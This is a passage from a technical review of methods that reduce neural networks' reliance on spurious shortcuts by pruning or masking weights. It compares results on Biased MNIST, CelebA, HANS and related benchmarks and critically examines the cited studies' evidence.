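| Last layer retrained on equal groups | Yes | 88.3 | 77.7 | 91.5 |

PruSC more than doubled the accuracy on malignant lesions with patches, even though its training data included none. The two methods in the last rows were trained with artificial examples of these lesions. On Waterbirds, those two methods still clearly outperformed PruSC, and DCWP did worse than ordinary training.

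Because PruSC does not target a named feature, it may also reduce reliance on several features at once. In a second CelebA experiment, with a smaller network, accuracy on blond people with beards rose from 42.3% to 92.1%, although that group has only 64 test images. This gain is not independent of the gain on gender, since beards and gender are correlated. When the groups were formed by hair colour and age, however, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.2% to 82.0%.

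### PruSC before fine-tuning

The figures so far come from fine-tuned networks. An ablation on CelebA, again with the smaller network, also tests the subnetwork without fine-tuning.

| Network | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full network, ordinary training | 50.2 |
| PruSC subnetwork as extracted | 43.7 |
| PruSC subnetwork after fine-tuning | 89.6 |
| Subnetwork found without the contrastive loss, after fine-tuning | 41.8 |
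| Full network, fine-tuned on the same balanced set | 78.9 |

When first extracted, the subnetwork is no more robust than the network it came from, and it becomes more robust only after its weights change. It therefore doesn't demonstrate Le and colleagues' conclusion that heavily biased networks contain smaller parts that have learned the features relevant to the task, though that conclusion may be true.

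The choice of mask still affects how well fine-tuning works. Fine-tuning on the same images brings the PruSC subnetwork to 89.6% and the full network to 78.9%. The subnetwork found with the ordinary loss stays at 41.8%, so that search seems to have deleted something necessary for fine-tuning. The contrastive loss apparently selects weights that are a good starting point for learning to classify hair without using gender, which is less than selecting weights that can already do it.

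Removing 40 to 50% of the weights worked best on CelebA, and removing more than 70% lowered both average and worst-group accuracy. With fewer than eight clusters, the results were low and varied from run to run, probably because the clusters mixed the groups.

### BISE: reweighting the biased images

De Moura Matos and colleagues try to find a subnetwork that works as extracted. Their method, Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE), resembles the search that Nahon and colleagues ran on unbiased images, and it also uses a second head that predicts the spurious feature. But BISE trains its gates on the original biased images, and in its standard form it needs a label for the spurious feature of each image.

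It uses this knowledge to reweight the loss. With $C$ classes and an aligned share of $\rho$, each aligned and each conflicting image gets the weight

$$r_{\text{aligned}}=\frac{1}{C\rho},\qquad r_{\text{conflicting}}=\frac{C-1}{C(1-\rho)}$$

The formulas follow from three requirements. Each weight should be inversely proportional to the share of its kind of image, the average weight should be 1, and all weights should be equal if the data are already unbiased, that is, if $\rho=1/C$. For ten classes and 99% aligned data, the weights are

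$$\frac{1}{10\times0.99}\approx0.10\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{9}{10\times0.01}=90$$

One conflicting image therefore counts as much as 891 aligned ones. The aligned images carry 10% of the total weight and the conflicting images 90%, the same shares as in a test set with random colours. BISE thus imitates an unbiased dataset using only a few conflicting images. Biased MNIST has about 600 of them at 99% alignment, each with a weight of 90, and about 60 at 99.9%, each with a weight of 900.

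A weakness of the imitation is that the vanilla model has already trained on those 600 images and may have memorised some of them, so a mask can have a low loss on them but fail on new ones. With only 240 filters to mask, the search can add little memorisation, but it cannot undo any that is already in the weights.

The full objective is that of Nahon and colleagues, with the reweighted loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ in place of the ordinary one:

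$$J=\mathcal{L}_r(y,\hat y)+\gamma\,\mathcal{I}(b,\hat b)$$

The second term is again the mutual information between the true colour and the second head's answer. On biased images, the digit predicts the colour, so penalising colour information would also penalise recognising digits. De Moura Matos and colleagues avoid this by computing the mutual information only on conflicting images. They set $\gamma$ to 1, a tenth of the value that Nahon and colleagues used.

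The search first trains the second head for 50 epochs, then updates the gates and the head together on each batch. After each drop in temperature, it trains the head alone for another 50 epochs so that the head adapts to the changed network. The extra training of the head was mostly unnecessary, because one epoch instead of 50 gave almost the same accuracy (95.9% compared with 96.1%).

After the search, the researchers keep the mask with the best accuracy on an unbiased validation set, if one exists. Otherwise they keep the last mask. Many of the main results use the validation set, so although the gates are trained only on biased data, the mask is often chosen using unbiased data.

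### BISE on coloured backgrounds

The table gives unbiased accuracy on Biased MNIST as a percentage. The weights are unchanged in the two middle columns and fine-tuned with the reweighted loss in the last column.

| Aligned share of training images | Vanilla model | Last mask | Mask chosen on validation data | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88.9 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| 99.5% | 75.1 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 96.3 |
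| 99.7% | 66.1 | 88.3 | 90.8 | 95.9 |
| 99.9% | 10.0 | 14.7 | 15.7 | 60.5 |

At bias levels up to 99.7%, most of the gain is possible with the weights frozen, and choosing the mask on validation data adds at most 2.5 points. This is the best evidence so far that a search on biased images can extract a more robust subnetwork. The results are about two to five points lower than those from the neuron mask that Nahon and colleagues found using unbiased images. This comparison is approximate because their vanilla models were trained separately and did much worse at 99.7%.

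In the last row, by contrast, fine-tuning raises accuracy from 15.7% to 60.5%, so the network learned to recognize shape mostly after the mask search had finished.

Some of the gain from fine-tuning in the other rows may come only from repairing damage done by pruning. The network uses batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's output using an average and a spread recorded during training. Deleting filters changes the inputs to later layers, so the recorded values become out of date. When De Moura Matos and colleagues updated these values during the search, without changing any weight, accuracy at 99.7% rose from 90.8% to 94.0%, which is more than half of the gain from fine-tuning.

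BISE also outperformed cruder ways to remove filters. Deleting filters at random made accuracy drop quickly. Deleting the filters with the smallest weights made it drop more slowly, but it never exceeded the vanilla model's accuracy. Accuracy improved only when filters were deleted in the order given by the learned gates, at sparsity levels near the one the search had chosen.

To find out what the two terms of the objective contribute, they switched each one off at 99% alignment.

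| Reweighting | Information penalty | Unbiased accuracy (%) | Weights removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91.9 | 5.8 |
| Yes | No | 96.0 | 18.5 |
| No | Yes | 91.1 | 18.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 96.1 | 20.9 |

The accuracy gain comes from reweighting. De Moura Matos and colleagues credit the information penalty with the sparsity. Without reweighting, the penalty does triple the share of weights removed, but with reweighting it adds only 2.4 points, less than the variation between runs.

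Accuracy in the first row is three points above the vanilla model, which is puzzling because a plain search on biased images should keep the shortcut. How the masks were chosen may explain this. The last row matches the result for masks chosen on unbiased validation data, so the other rows probably use masks chosen the same way. Picking the best of many masks on that data favours any that happen to rely less on colour.

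Nahon and colleagues' method did worse on biased images. When de Moura Matos and colleagues ran it at 99% alignment, it scored 80.6%, eight points below the vanilla model. They did not isolate the cause, but the method lacks the reweighting and heavily penalises colour information.

### The colour that remains

De Moura Matos and colleagues also measured how much colour information their subnetwork keeps. They trained new heads to predict the background colour, this time on unbiased images, so that the heads could not infer the colour from the digit. Heads were right 97.6% of the time on the vanilla model and 82.1% of the time on the BISE subnetwork (with a standard deviation of 7.3 points between runs).

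The search could not adapt to these new heads, which show that most of the colour information remains in the subnetworks. The search seems to have reduced the effect of colour on the digit scores far more than it reduced the colour information itself. The paper's term "bias-free", which it puts in quotation marks, is therefore too strong for these subnetworks.

### Faces, comments and damaged photographs

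Most people in CelebA are not blond, and most of the blond people are women. BISE reweights the images to account for both imbalances, giving each combination of hair colour and gender a quarter of the total weight. A blond man in the training set therefore counts about 16 times as much as a blond woman. The search removed about two thirds of the network's weights. Accuracy rose from 76.5% for the vanilla model to 89.7% for the extracted subnetwork, and to 91.8% after fine-tuning. The best competing method reached 91.4%.

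By contrast, PruSC's extracted subnetwork, also from a ResNet-18, had an accuracy of 74.4% on a balanced CelebA test set. The two studies used different vanilla models and different kinds of mask, but the difference in supervision is probably important. BISE had the gender label of every training image, while PruSC had to rely on clusters.

For CivilComments, De Moura Matos and colleagues used BERT and placed gates on neurons in its feedforward layers, which process each word's representation separately, and in its pooler, a layer just before the class scores. The vanilla model had a worst-group accuracy of 59.6%. With a mask chosen on validation data, the subnetwork reached 80.4%, matching GroupDRO, and fine-tuning raised this only to 81.0%. With the last mask, however, the subnetwork reached 67.9%. More than half of the improvement depends on having a suitable validation set, which someone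 with only biased data would not have.

Corrupted CIFAR-10 shows where the method stops working. All the masks in this table are last masks.

| Aligned share of training images | Vanilla model (%) | Subnetwork as extracted (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Weights removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47.2 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 82.3 |
| 98% | 33.4 | 42.8 | 50.5 | 89.6 |
| 99% | 26.9 | 23.1 | 42.4 | 92.2 |
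| 99.5% | 22.0 | 21.9 | 34.2 | 77.8 |

At 99% and 99.5%, the extracted subnetworks do not improve on the vanilla model. The 23.1% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 11.4 points, so the result at that level depends largely on chance. Fine-tuning helps at every level, but it changes the weights, so the improvement is weak evidence of what the frozen network contained.

De Moura Matos and colleagues write that BISE can succeed only if the vanilla model contains an unbiased subnetwork. At 99.5% alignment, a better subnetwork than the one BISE found probably existed, and the search on biased images missed it. Nahon and colleagues found a subnetwork with 52.0% accuracy at that alignment, in the same kind of pretrained network and with a similar vanilla accuracy. They had unbiased images and removed only a few per cent of the weights, while BISE removed more than three quarters.

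One likely reason is that the vanilla model memorised the conflicting photographs. At 99.5%, there are only about 250 of them, each with a weight of 180, and the model was trained on them for 200 epochs. If it memorised most of them, the search cannot use their loss to identify the filters that recognise objects in general.

### Without labels for the spurious feature

BISE can also use estimated labels for the spurious feature. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained a second network for a single epoch and used its predictions as the labels. On Biased MNIST, such a network has learned little besides colour. If it classifies a three on a blue background as a seven, the search correctly treats blue as the colour associated with sevens.

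With these guesses, accuracy was 95.8%, 92.0% and 90.4% at the first three levels of alignment, within half a point of the results with true labels. On CelebA, accuracy was 87.5% with a mask chosen on validation data and 85.1% with the last mask, compared with 89.7% with true labels. These two figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the three best random seeds. The guesses depend on the same assumption as DCWP's flags, that a briefly trained network has learned only the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues found cases where that assumption fails.

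The methods differ in the supervision they need beyond class labels:

| Method | Labels for the search | Other information used in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| MRM, standard version | None | None |
| DCWP | None, but a biased network flags examples | Fine-tuning weights set according to the known share of conflicting images; unbiased accuracy used to select the model on Biased FFHQ |
| PruSC | None, but clusters stand in for groups | None |
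| BISE | The spurious feature of every training example | An unbiased validation set, where available, to choose the mask |
| BISE with guessed labels | None, but a briefly trained network supplies them | The same |

BISE relies on true labels for the spurious feature, so someone must know what the shortcut is and label it. This makes the method much less widely applicable than the phrase "biased data only" may suggest. Wrong labels are less of a problem. When the researchers replaced some of the colour labels with random ones, BISE still beat the vanilla model at every noise level they tried, though sometimes only by a small margin.

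### Two background colours

BISE has trouble when there are two shortcuts. On Multi-Color MNIST, it uses one extra head for each colour. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last row is recalculated for a test set in which both colours are random.

| Left colour / right colour | Vanilla model | BISE as extracted | BISE after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned / aligned | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
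| Aligned / conflicting | 97.2 | 88.8 | 97.5 |
| Conflicting / aligned | 30.3 | 44.5 | 71.1 |
| Conflicting / conflicting | 5.2 | 7.7 | 13.7 |
| Average of the four groups | 58.2 | 60.3 | 70.6 |
| Both colours random | 16.7 | 19.2 | 27.3 |

The extracted subnetwork relies less on the left colour and more on the right one. Its accuracy rises by 14 points on images where only the right colour is aligned and falls by 8 points on images where only the left colour is aligned. It is still below chance when both colours conflict. Fine-tuning mostly teaches the network to use whichever colour is aligned, and the network still classifies fewer than one in seven images correctly when both colours conflict.

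The loss weights contribute to this. The left colour aligns with the class in 99% of the training images and the right colour in 95%. De Moura Matos and colleagues multiply the inverse shares for the two colours, which gives weights of about 1.1, 20, 105 and 2,000 to the four combinations of aligned and conflicting colours. If the two colours vary independently, each group then holds a quarter of the total weight, so at least one colour indicates the correct class in three quarters of the reweighted data. In data with random colours, both colours would conflict with the class in 81% of the images. Weights that matched those shares would favour shape more strongly in the search, but they would put 81% of the loss weight on about 30 of every 60,000 training images.

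## Masks in language models trained on biased text

In text classifiers, the spurious feature is usually a pattern of words. Word overlap in MNLI, for example, can lead a network to predict that "the doctor saw the lawyer" implies "the lawyer saw the doctor". Liu and colleagues searched for subnetworks of BERT that avoid such mistakes. They masked individual weights, whereas De Moura Matos and colleagues masked neurons to raise BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments.

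### Three tasks and a loss that discounts the shortcut

Liu and colleagues used three tasks. The first is MNLI, with HANS as the challenge set. In the second, QQP, the classifier decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Word overlap is a shortcut here as well, and the challenge set PAWS contains many pairs that share their words but differ in meaning. In the third, FEVER, the classifier decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. A classifier can often predict the label from the claim's wording alone, and the challenge set FEVER-Symmetric removes the correlation between wording and label.

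To discourage the shortcut, they used a loss called product of experts. It needs a second classifier that knows only the shortcut. For word overlap, this bias model is a linear classifier with inputs such as the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first. If $p_m$ is BERT's list of class probabilities, $p_b$ the bias model's list and $y$ the correct class, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\Bigl[\operatorname{softmax}\bigl(\log p_m+\log p_b\bigr)\Bigr]_y$$

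The formula multiplies the two probabilities for each class and rescales the products so they add up to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's rescaled product.

Suppose BERT gives the doctor and lawyer pair probabilities of 0.6 for "entailment", 0.3 for "neutral" and 0.1 for "contradiction". The overlap is complete, so the bias model gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The products are 0.48, 0.03 and 0.01, which rescale to 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02. The correct answer is "neutral", so this pair is bias-conflicting. The table compares it with an aligned pair that has the same predictions but whose correct answer is "entailment". The last two columns show how strongly the gradient pushes up BERT's score for the correct class.

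| Pair | Ordinary loss | Product-of-experts loss | Push, ordinary loss | Push, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Conflicting | 1.20 | 2.85 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The conflicting pair's gradient is less than twice as large as the aligned pair's with the ordinary loss, but 12 times as large with product of experts. Repeating what the bias model already supplies does little to lower BERT's loss, so BERT has to learn something else. At test time, BERT makes predictions without the bias model.

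This method doesn't need a label for the spurious feature of each example, but someone has to know the shortcut well enough to choose the bias model's inputs. Liu and colleagues also tried two other losses that use the same bias model, and both improved results on the challenge sets in almost every case. One of them, confidence regularisation, gave only mild gains but kept more of the ordinary accuracy.

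### Three ways to combine pruning and fine-tuning

BERT learns from a large body of general text before anyone fine-tunes it for a task, so a search can start from two sets of weights. Liu and colleagues tested three procedures:

1. Fine-tune BERT on the task, then prune it.
2. Find a mask, reset the remaining weights to their pretrained values and fine-tune only those.
3. Train a mask over the pretrained weights and never fine-tune them.

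They compared mask training with iterative magnitude pruning, which alternates between deleting the smallest weights and retraining the rest.

In the first procedure, subnetworks of the ordinary fine-tuned BERT kept at least 95% of its accuracy on ordinary test data at sparsities of up to 70%. Pruning with the ordinary loss slightly improved results on HANS and PAWS, and using product of experts improved them more, even though mask training changed no weights. The masks trained with product of experts did about as well as masks from a BERT that was also fine-tuned that way, so debiasing the full network first isn't necessary. Mask training generally beat magnitude pruning, except at 90% sparsity on some tasks, where neither did well.

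At 70 to 90% sparsity, some subnetworks' PAWS scores rose just as their ordinary accuracy collapsed. This apparent success is misleading. In the Quora version of PAWS, 71.8% of the pairs are not paraphrases, but the biased BERT calls most of them paraphrases, so even random guessing scores better than it does.

Liu and colleagues report most results for standard BERT only as graphs, but give numbers for two related models, RoBERTa-base and BERT-large. The table shows accuracy on HANS in per cent. All the masks were trained with product of experts on weights from ordinary fine-tuning.

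| Network | RoBERTa-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Full network, ordinary fine-tuning | 68.3 | 69.4 |
| Full network, fine-tuned with product of experts | 76.2 | 76.3 |
| Mask, 50% of weights removed | 75.2 | 75.4 |
| Mask, 70% removed | 68.6 | 60.2 |
| Mask, sparsity raised gradually from 50% to 70% | 72.0 | 70.2 |

At 50% sparsity, deleting weights achieves almost 90% of the gain from fine-tuning with the same loss, and lowers MNLI accuracy by less than two points. At 70% sparsity, the search for weights to delete failed on BERT-large for some random seeds, but raising the sparsity gradually made it much more reliable.

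Liu and colleagues picked the mask with the best accuracy on ordinary held-out data, without using the challenge sets directly. This is an advantage over the method of De Moura Matos and colleagues, who chose masks using unbiased validation data. When Liu and colleagues searched fine-tuned networks, however, they considered only masks from the last 30% of the search, because earlier masks had good ordinary accuracy but generalised poorly to the challenge sets. Their selection therefore depended slightly on the challenge results.

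### A robust solution in the weights or in the mask

Liu and colleagues conclude from the first procedure that the biased BERT already encodes a less biased solution. Their third procedure weakens this inference. With either loss, masks over pretrained weights, which had never been trained on the task, matched fully fine-tuned BERT at sparsities below 50%. In that case the mask search must have taught the network the task, so it may also have supplied part of the less biased solution in the fine-tuned network. A mask has ample capacity for this, since one over 84 million weights has about 135 times as many bits as all the labels in MNLI's training set.

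Some fine-tuning before the mask search helps. Liu and colleagues started the search from copies of BERT saved at different points during ordinary fine-tuning. On MNLI, a search from the pretrained weights was slower and ended with lower accuracy, especially on HANS. Starting after 20,000 steps, about 55% of the full run, gave results close to those from the fully fine-tuned network. For QQP and FEVER, about 44% was enough. One could therefore skip much of the fine-tuning, but one can identify these starting points only by comparing all the searches afterwards. Liu and colleagues suggest stopping fine-tuning when accuracy no longer improves, but did not test this.

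The second procedure tests whether the mask itself protects against the shortcut. Subnetworks found with product of experts, then reset and fine-tuned with the ordinary loss, did better on the challenge sets than the full BERT fine-tuned the same way. Most improved clearly further when fine-tuning also used product of experts. The choice of weights helps, but the loss used in the final training also matters, as with the pruned image networks of Park and colleagues.

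### Masks that are almost unbiased

To estimate how well a subnetwork could perform, Liu and colleagues added examples without the shortcut to the search data. For MNLI, they added the 30,000 HANS training examples. Subnetworks of the fine-tuned BERT then reached nearly 100% on the HANS test examples at sparsities from 20 to 70%, and their ordinary accuracy was close to the full network's. The researchers also reset a subnetwork with 50% sparsity to its pretrained weights and fine-tuned it on MNLI alone with the ordinary loss. It still scored nearly 90% on HANS.

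The second result is more surprising because nothing in that fine-tuning discouraged the shortcut. But "almost unbiased" may overstate it. The training and test sentences in HANS are built from templates in the same way, so a mask could learn the templates without learning to handle word overlap in general. Testing the HANS masks on PAWS, or on sentences written by people, would help show which of these happened.

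The masks did less well on the other tasks, where they substantially narrowed the gap between ordinary and challenge data but did not close it. For FEVER-Symmetric, the search had only 708 suitable examples, which Liu and colleagues copied ten times.

### Debiasing masks that can be switched off

In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) also trained masks over a fine-tuned BERT with frozen weights, but their bias models can be built without a description of the shortcut. They used a copy of BERT trained on very few examples (2,000 for MNLI) and BERT-Tiny, which has two layers. Both should learn easy cues and miss harder ones. The main mask search uses a focal loss, which reduces the influence of examples that the bias model gets right.

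The search uses thresholded scores, as Liu and colleagues' does. The table compares these masks with full networks retrained using the same loss. "Negation" is a set of MNLI pairs whose second sentence contains a word such as "not" but whose correct answer is "entailment". Figures are percentages, and a dash means that Meissner and colleagues report no result.

| Method (bias model) | MNLI | HANS | Negation | PAWS | FEVER-Symmetric |
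|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.4 | 62.0 | 78.5 | 44.3 | 64.1 |
| Mask, ordinary loss | 83.2 | 64.2 | 77.9 | 37.6 | 63.3 |
| Retrained (few examples) | 81.0 | 67.1 | 74.8 | – | 65.1 |
| Retrained (BERT-Tiny) | 83.0 | 67.8 | 72.4 | 43.5 | 65.8 |
| Mask (few examples) | 81.9 | 68.7 | 75.6 | – | 64.9 |
| Mask (BERT-Tiny) | 82.2 | 67.9 | 74.0 | 44.3 | 63.4 |
| Mask (second sentence only) | 82.9 | 64.3 | 79.0 | – | – |

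The masks work about as well as retraining, but neither works very well. Half the HANS examples are entailments, so a classifier that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. *UNMASK* (2026) found that almost every debiasing method it tested kept accuracy on the entailment half above 97%. If the same holds here, the best mask raises accuracy on the other half from roughly 24% to 37%, so the network still follows the shortcut on most of those examples.

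The mask trained with the ordinary loss, which serves as a control, accounts for about two points of the gain on HANS and considerably worsens performance on PAWS. Plain pruning therefore isn't a dependable remedy, although it helped slightly on both datasets in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

The last row shows that a mask can be specific to one shortcut. The bias model for this mask receives only the second sentence, so it can learn that "not" suggests a contradiction but cannot measure word overlap. The mask does slightly better than ordinary BERT on negation, where all the other masks do worse. On HANS it does no better than the mask trained with the ordinary loss. Reducing reliance on one shortcut does not necessarily reduce reliance on another, and may increase it.

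Switching masks at test time could be a practical solution to this problem. A mask takes one bit per weight, or about 10 megabytes for BERT's layers, while a second copy of the whole network takes about 440 megabytes at the usual precision. A user could store several masks and return to the original network at any time. But someone still has to decide which mask suits which input, and finding a mask is slow. Meissner and colleagues had to run the search for 12 epochs.

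In the mask they examined, the search had removed more weights from the early layers than from the late ones, and more from the attention parts than from the other layers. They suggest that attention heads may play an important role in encoding the bias. They also point out that the search may have removed more weights from the early layers simply because late layers are more specific to the task, so deleting weights there does more damage. Comparing this mask with the one trained using the ordinary loss would show which deletions are related to the shortcut.

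### Masks against gender stereotypes

In *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them*, Joniak and Aizawa (2022) mainly studied where a bias is located in a model. They froze BERT's weights and trained masks over its attention heads, using a loss that makes the representations of gendered words such as "man" and "woman" independent of those of stereotyped words such as "doctor" and "nurse".

Joniak and Aizawa measured bias partly by how often BERT prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, with 50% as the ideal. The original model scored 62.8%. Masks over small square blocks of weights brought this to between 49 and 56%, but no search with blocks of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 completely removed more than one of BERT's 144 attention heads. They take this as a sign that the bias is spread over many heads.

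These masks also lowered the average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, from 79.3 to between 62 and 68, and the score on judging whether sentences are grammatical from 58.6 to at most 15.5. A network that no longer distinguishes sentences well would also score closer to 50% on the stereotype test, so the lower preference for stereotypes may come partly from a general loss of ability. The natural control would be a randomly masked network with the same GLUE score.

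### Modules that remove an attribute

Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022), in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, pursue the same flexibility in a different way. Their "subnetworks" are small sets of changes to the weights, so they are not subnetworks in the sense of what remains after deletion. To remove information about an attribute $\rho$, such as gender, from a network with weights $\theta$, they use

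$$f(x;\theta+\delta_\rho),\qquad \delta_\rho=m_\rho\odot w_\rho$$

where $w_\rho$ holds the changes and the mask $m_\rho$ sets most of them to zero. Adding $\delta_\rho$ switches the module on, and leaving it out restores the original network. Adding $\delta_{\text{gender}}+\delta_{\text{age}}$ should remove both attributes.

Each module is trained with three losses, which keep task accuracy high, penalise information about the attribute, and keep the number of changed weights small. In the main experiments, the second loss uses an adversary, an extra head trained to predict the attribute while the module is trained to make it fail. The modules can be trained together with the main network, or afterwards with the main network frozen.

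To see how much information about the attribute remained, Hauzenberger and colleagues froze the finished network and trained new heads, called probes, to predict it. The table gives task accuracy and then the probe's accuracy, in per cent, with the adversarial loss. One task is to name a person's occupation from a short biography, with gender as the attribute. The other is to detect hateful or abusive tweets, with dialect as the attribute.

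| BERT | Occupation / gender | Tweets / dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.1 / 67.2 | 82.0 / 93.0 |
| All weights trained to remove the attribute | 84.2 / 56.9 | 81.9 / 84.5 |
| Module trained afterwards | 84.5 / 61.6 | 81.3 / 66.0 |
| Module trained alongside | 84.2 / 53.7 | 81.2 / 75.4 |

Task accuracy hardly changes. The jointly trained module removes most of the gender information that the probe could detect (guessing gives 50% accuracy). Dialect remains fairly easy to detect, and those results vary a lot between runs.

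A third dataset is used to test combinations. The task is to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, and the attributes are the author's gender and age group. Each cell gives accuracy on the task, on gender and on age. There are five age groups, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy on age. Ordinary fine-tuning scores 93.5% on the task, 70.4% on gender and 53.6% on age.

| Module added | Trained afterwards | Trained alongside |
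|---|---|---|
| Gender | 93.7 / 57.0 / 45.4 | 93.5 / 53.0 / 32.2 |
| Age | 93.7 / 63.7 / 31.7 | 93.5 / 53.8 / 30.1 |
| Both, trained separately | 92.3 / 57.7 / 32.0 | 93.5 / 52.8 / 30.2 |
| One module trained for both | 93.6 / 52.6 / 30.9 | 93.8 / 52.3 / 28.3 |

Two separately trained modules, used together, remove each attribute about as well as the module for that attribute does alone. But only modules trained after the model has learned its task are really selective. When modules are trained alongside the task, the gender module removes nearly as much age information as the age module does, so choosing between them makes little difference. Hauzenberger and colleagues attribute this overlap to a correlation between gender and age in the data. That can't be the whole explanation, because both training methods use the same data.

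The gender module for tweets changes only 0.01% of the weights, and the age module changes 1%, the maximum allowed. In the biographies, the changes for gender are concentrated in the lower layers, while those for age and dialect are mostly near the top.

These experiments measure whether an attribute is readable, not whether the network relies on it, and the BISE subnetworks for coloured digits showed that the two can differ. Testing the modules on biographies in which gender no longer predicts occupation would show whether they also remove a shortcut.

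### Larger generative models

Larger models still use the word-overlap shortcut. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in a prompt-based set-up, both got about 99% of the HANS entailments right but only 42 to 43% of the non-entailments. These models have about 70 to 80 times as many weights as BERT, and they did far better than BERT's 0% on subject–object swaps. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) reports that larger models generally cope better than smaller ones when a test combines several simple shortcuts.

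Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning*, trained binary masks on language models with up to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model, froze its weights, and then trained the mask with the same kind of thresholded scores that Liu and colleagues used. On an instruction-following test, the mask raised LLaMA 3.1 8B's score from 59.6% to 65.6%. A random mask gave 58.8% and deleting the smallest weights gave 59.8%, so the choice of weights mattered. The gain on school mathematics was only half a point. They trained the masks to improve task performance and did not test them on shortcuts.

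Switchable masks also work in larger models, at least for style of behaviour. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, made masks for different personas without training. For each persona, they kept the weights with the highest scores when size was multiplied by average input activity on texts typical of that persona. On a test of power-seeking answers, LLaMA 3 8B scored 60.5% with the best mask, 45.5% with a prompt and 69.5% with fine-tuning. Some similar personality types merged.

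None of these studies trains a mask against a known shortcut over the frozen weights of a large generative model and then tests the masked model on a challenge set such as HANS, so the main BERT finding remains untested at this scale. The closest experiments remove weights, or parts of them, in other ways.

Plain pruning looks riskier here than it did in BERT. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) pruned three models with 4 to 9 billion weights and asked them questions whose correct answer was that the text didn't give enough information. With half its weights removed, Mistral 7B chose the stereotyped answer 51.9% of the time, up from 28.2%, although its general ability to predict text had barely declined. The other two models hardly changed with half their weights removed. With 70% removed, all three gave stereotyped answers 33 to 41% of the time. Random guessing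 would give 33%, so part of that increase may reflect lost ability rather than stronger stereotypes.

Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, try to prevent such damage during pruning. Their method feeds each layer pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, with inputs $X_0$ and $X_1$. It then looks for pruned weights $\tilde W$ that keep the outputs of the original weights $W$:

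$$\tfrac12\sum_{i\in\{0,1\}}\|WX_i-\tilde WX_i\|^2+\|W\Delta X-\tilde W\Delta X\|^2,\qquad \Delta X=X_0-X_1$$

The last term preserves the difference between the layer's outputs for the two groups. The method does not learn a mask by gradient descent. It adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones, so the resulting subnetwork does not keep its trained weights.

With a quarter of its weights removed, LLaMA 3.1 8B correctly answered "not stated" on 60.5% of the questions in one stereotype test. The same pruning method without the extra term gave 35.6%, and the unpruned model scored 30.1%. The objective doesn't explain why the pruned model should beat the original, since it is only meant to keep the layers as they were. Proskurina and colleagues suspect that LLaMA's answers changed so much because the model had low confidence in them to begin with. On a second test, the pruned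 model scored 70.7%, below the original's 76.4%. Under a stricter pattern that removes two of every four weights, the extra term slightly lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score on the first test, from 28.5% to 24.9%, until the researchers added ordinary dialogues to the sample texts.

The closest counterpart to the BERT experiments is *Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026), which tests three models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on MNLI, QQP, FEVER and CivilComments. For each weight matrix, they subtract the pretrained values from the fine-tuned ones, split the difference into directions ordered by how large a change each one makes, and keep only the largest 5 to 20% of the directions. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, this reduced the accuracy gap between examples with and without the shortcut by 23 to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Keeping random directions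 or the smallest ones worked less well on CivilComments.

This suggests that fine-tuning a larger model also leaves the shortcut partly separable from the task, although the separation is between directions, and a mask over single weights might not find it. Some of the gain may come simply from cutting away most of the fine-tuning, which moves the model back towards its pretrained state, where it may rely less on the shortcut. Sun and Troitskii say they can't yet tell the two effects apart. Cutting the directions needs no group labels, but they used test results by group to choose the best cut for each model. Someone without such labels would have to guess how much to remove.

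## Scoring parts by their contribution and removing the biased ones

Researchers can also look for biased parts without training a mask. They score each part of the network by its contribution to an output, then switch off the parts that seem to contribute to the shortcut. After scoring, the main choice left is how many parts to remove, so this approach allows much less freedom than a mask search to build a new function. But the outcome depends heavily on the scoring method, and common methods can give conflicting scores even for a single neuron.

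### Scores for the inputs of one neuron

Suppose a neuron adds the outputs of two units, subtracts 2 and replaces a negative result with zero. For a certain image, the unit that responds to colour outputs 4 and the unit that responds to shape outputs 1, so the neuron outputs 3. The table gives each unit's contribution according to four scores.

| Score | Colour unit | Shape unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
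| Deletion | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Activation times gradient | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Relevance propagation | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

The deletion score is the drop in output after setting one unit to zero. Without the colour unit the neuron outputs 0, and without the shape unit it outputs 2. Measuring these drops takes a separate run of the network for each unit. Activation times gradient estimates all the drops at once by multiplying each unit's output by the slope of the neuron's output with respect to that unit, which is 1 for both units here. The estimate for colour is too high because the slope does not reflect that the neuron's output cannot fall below zero.

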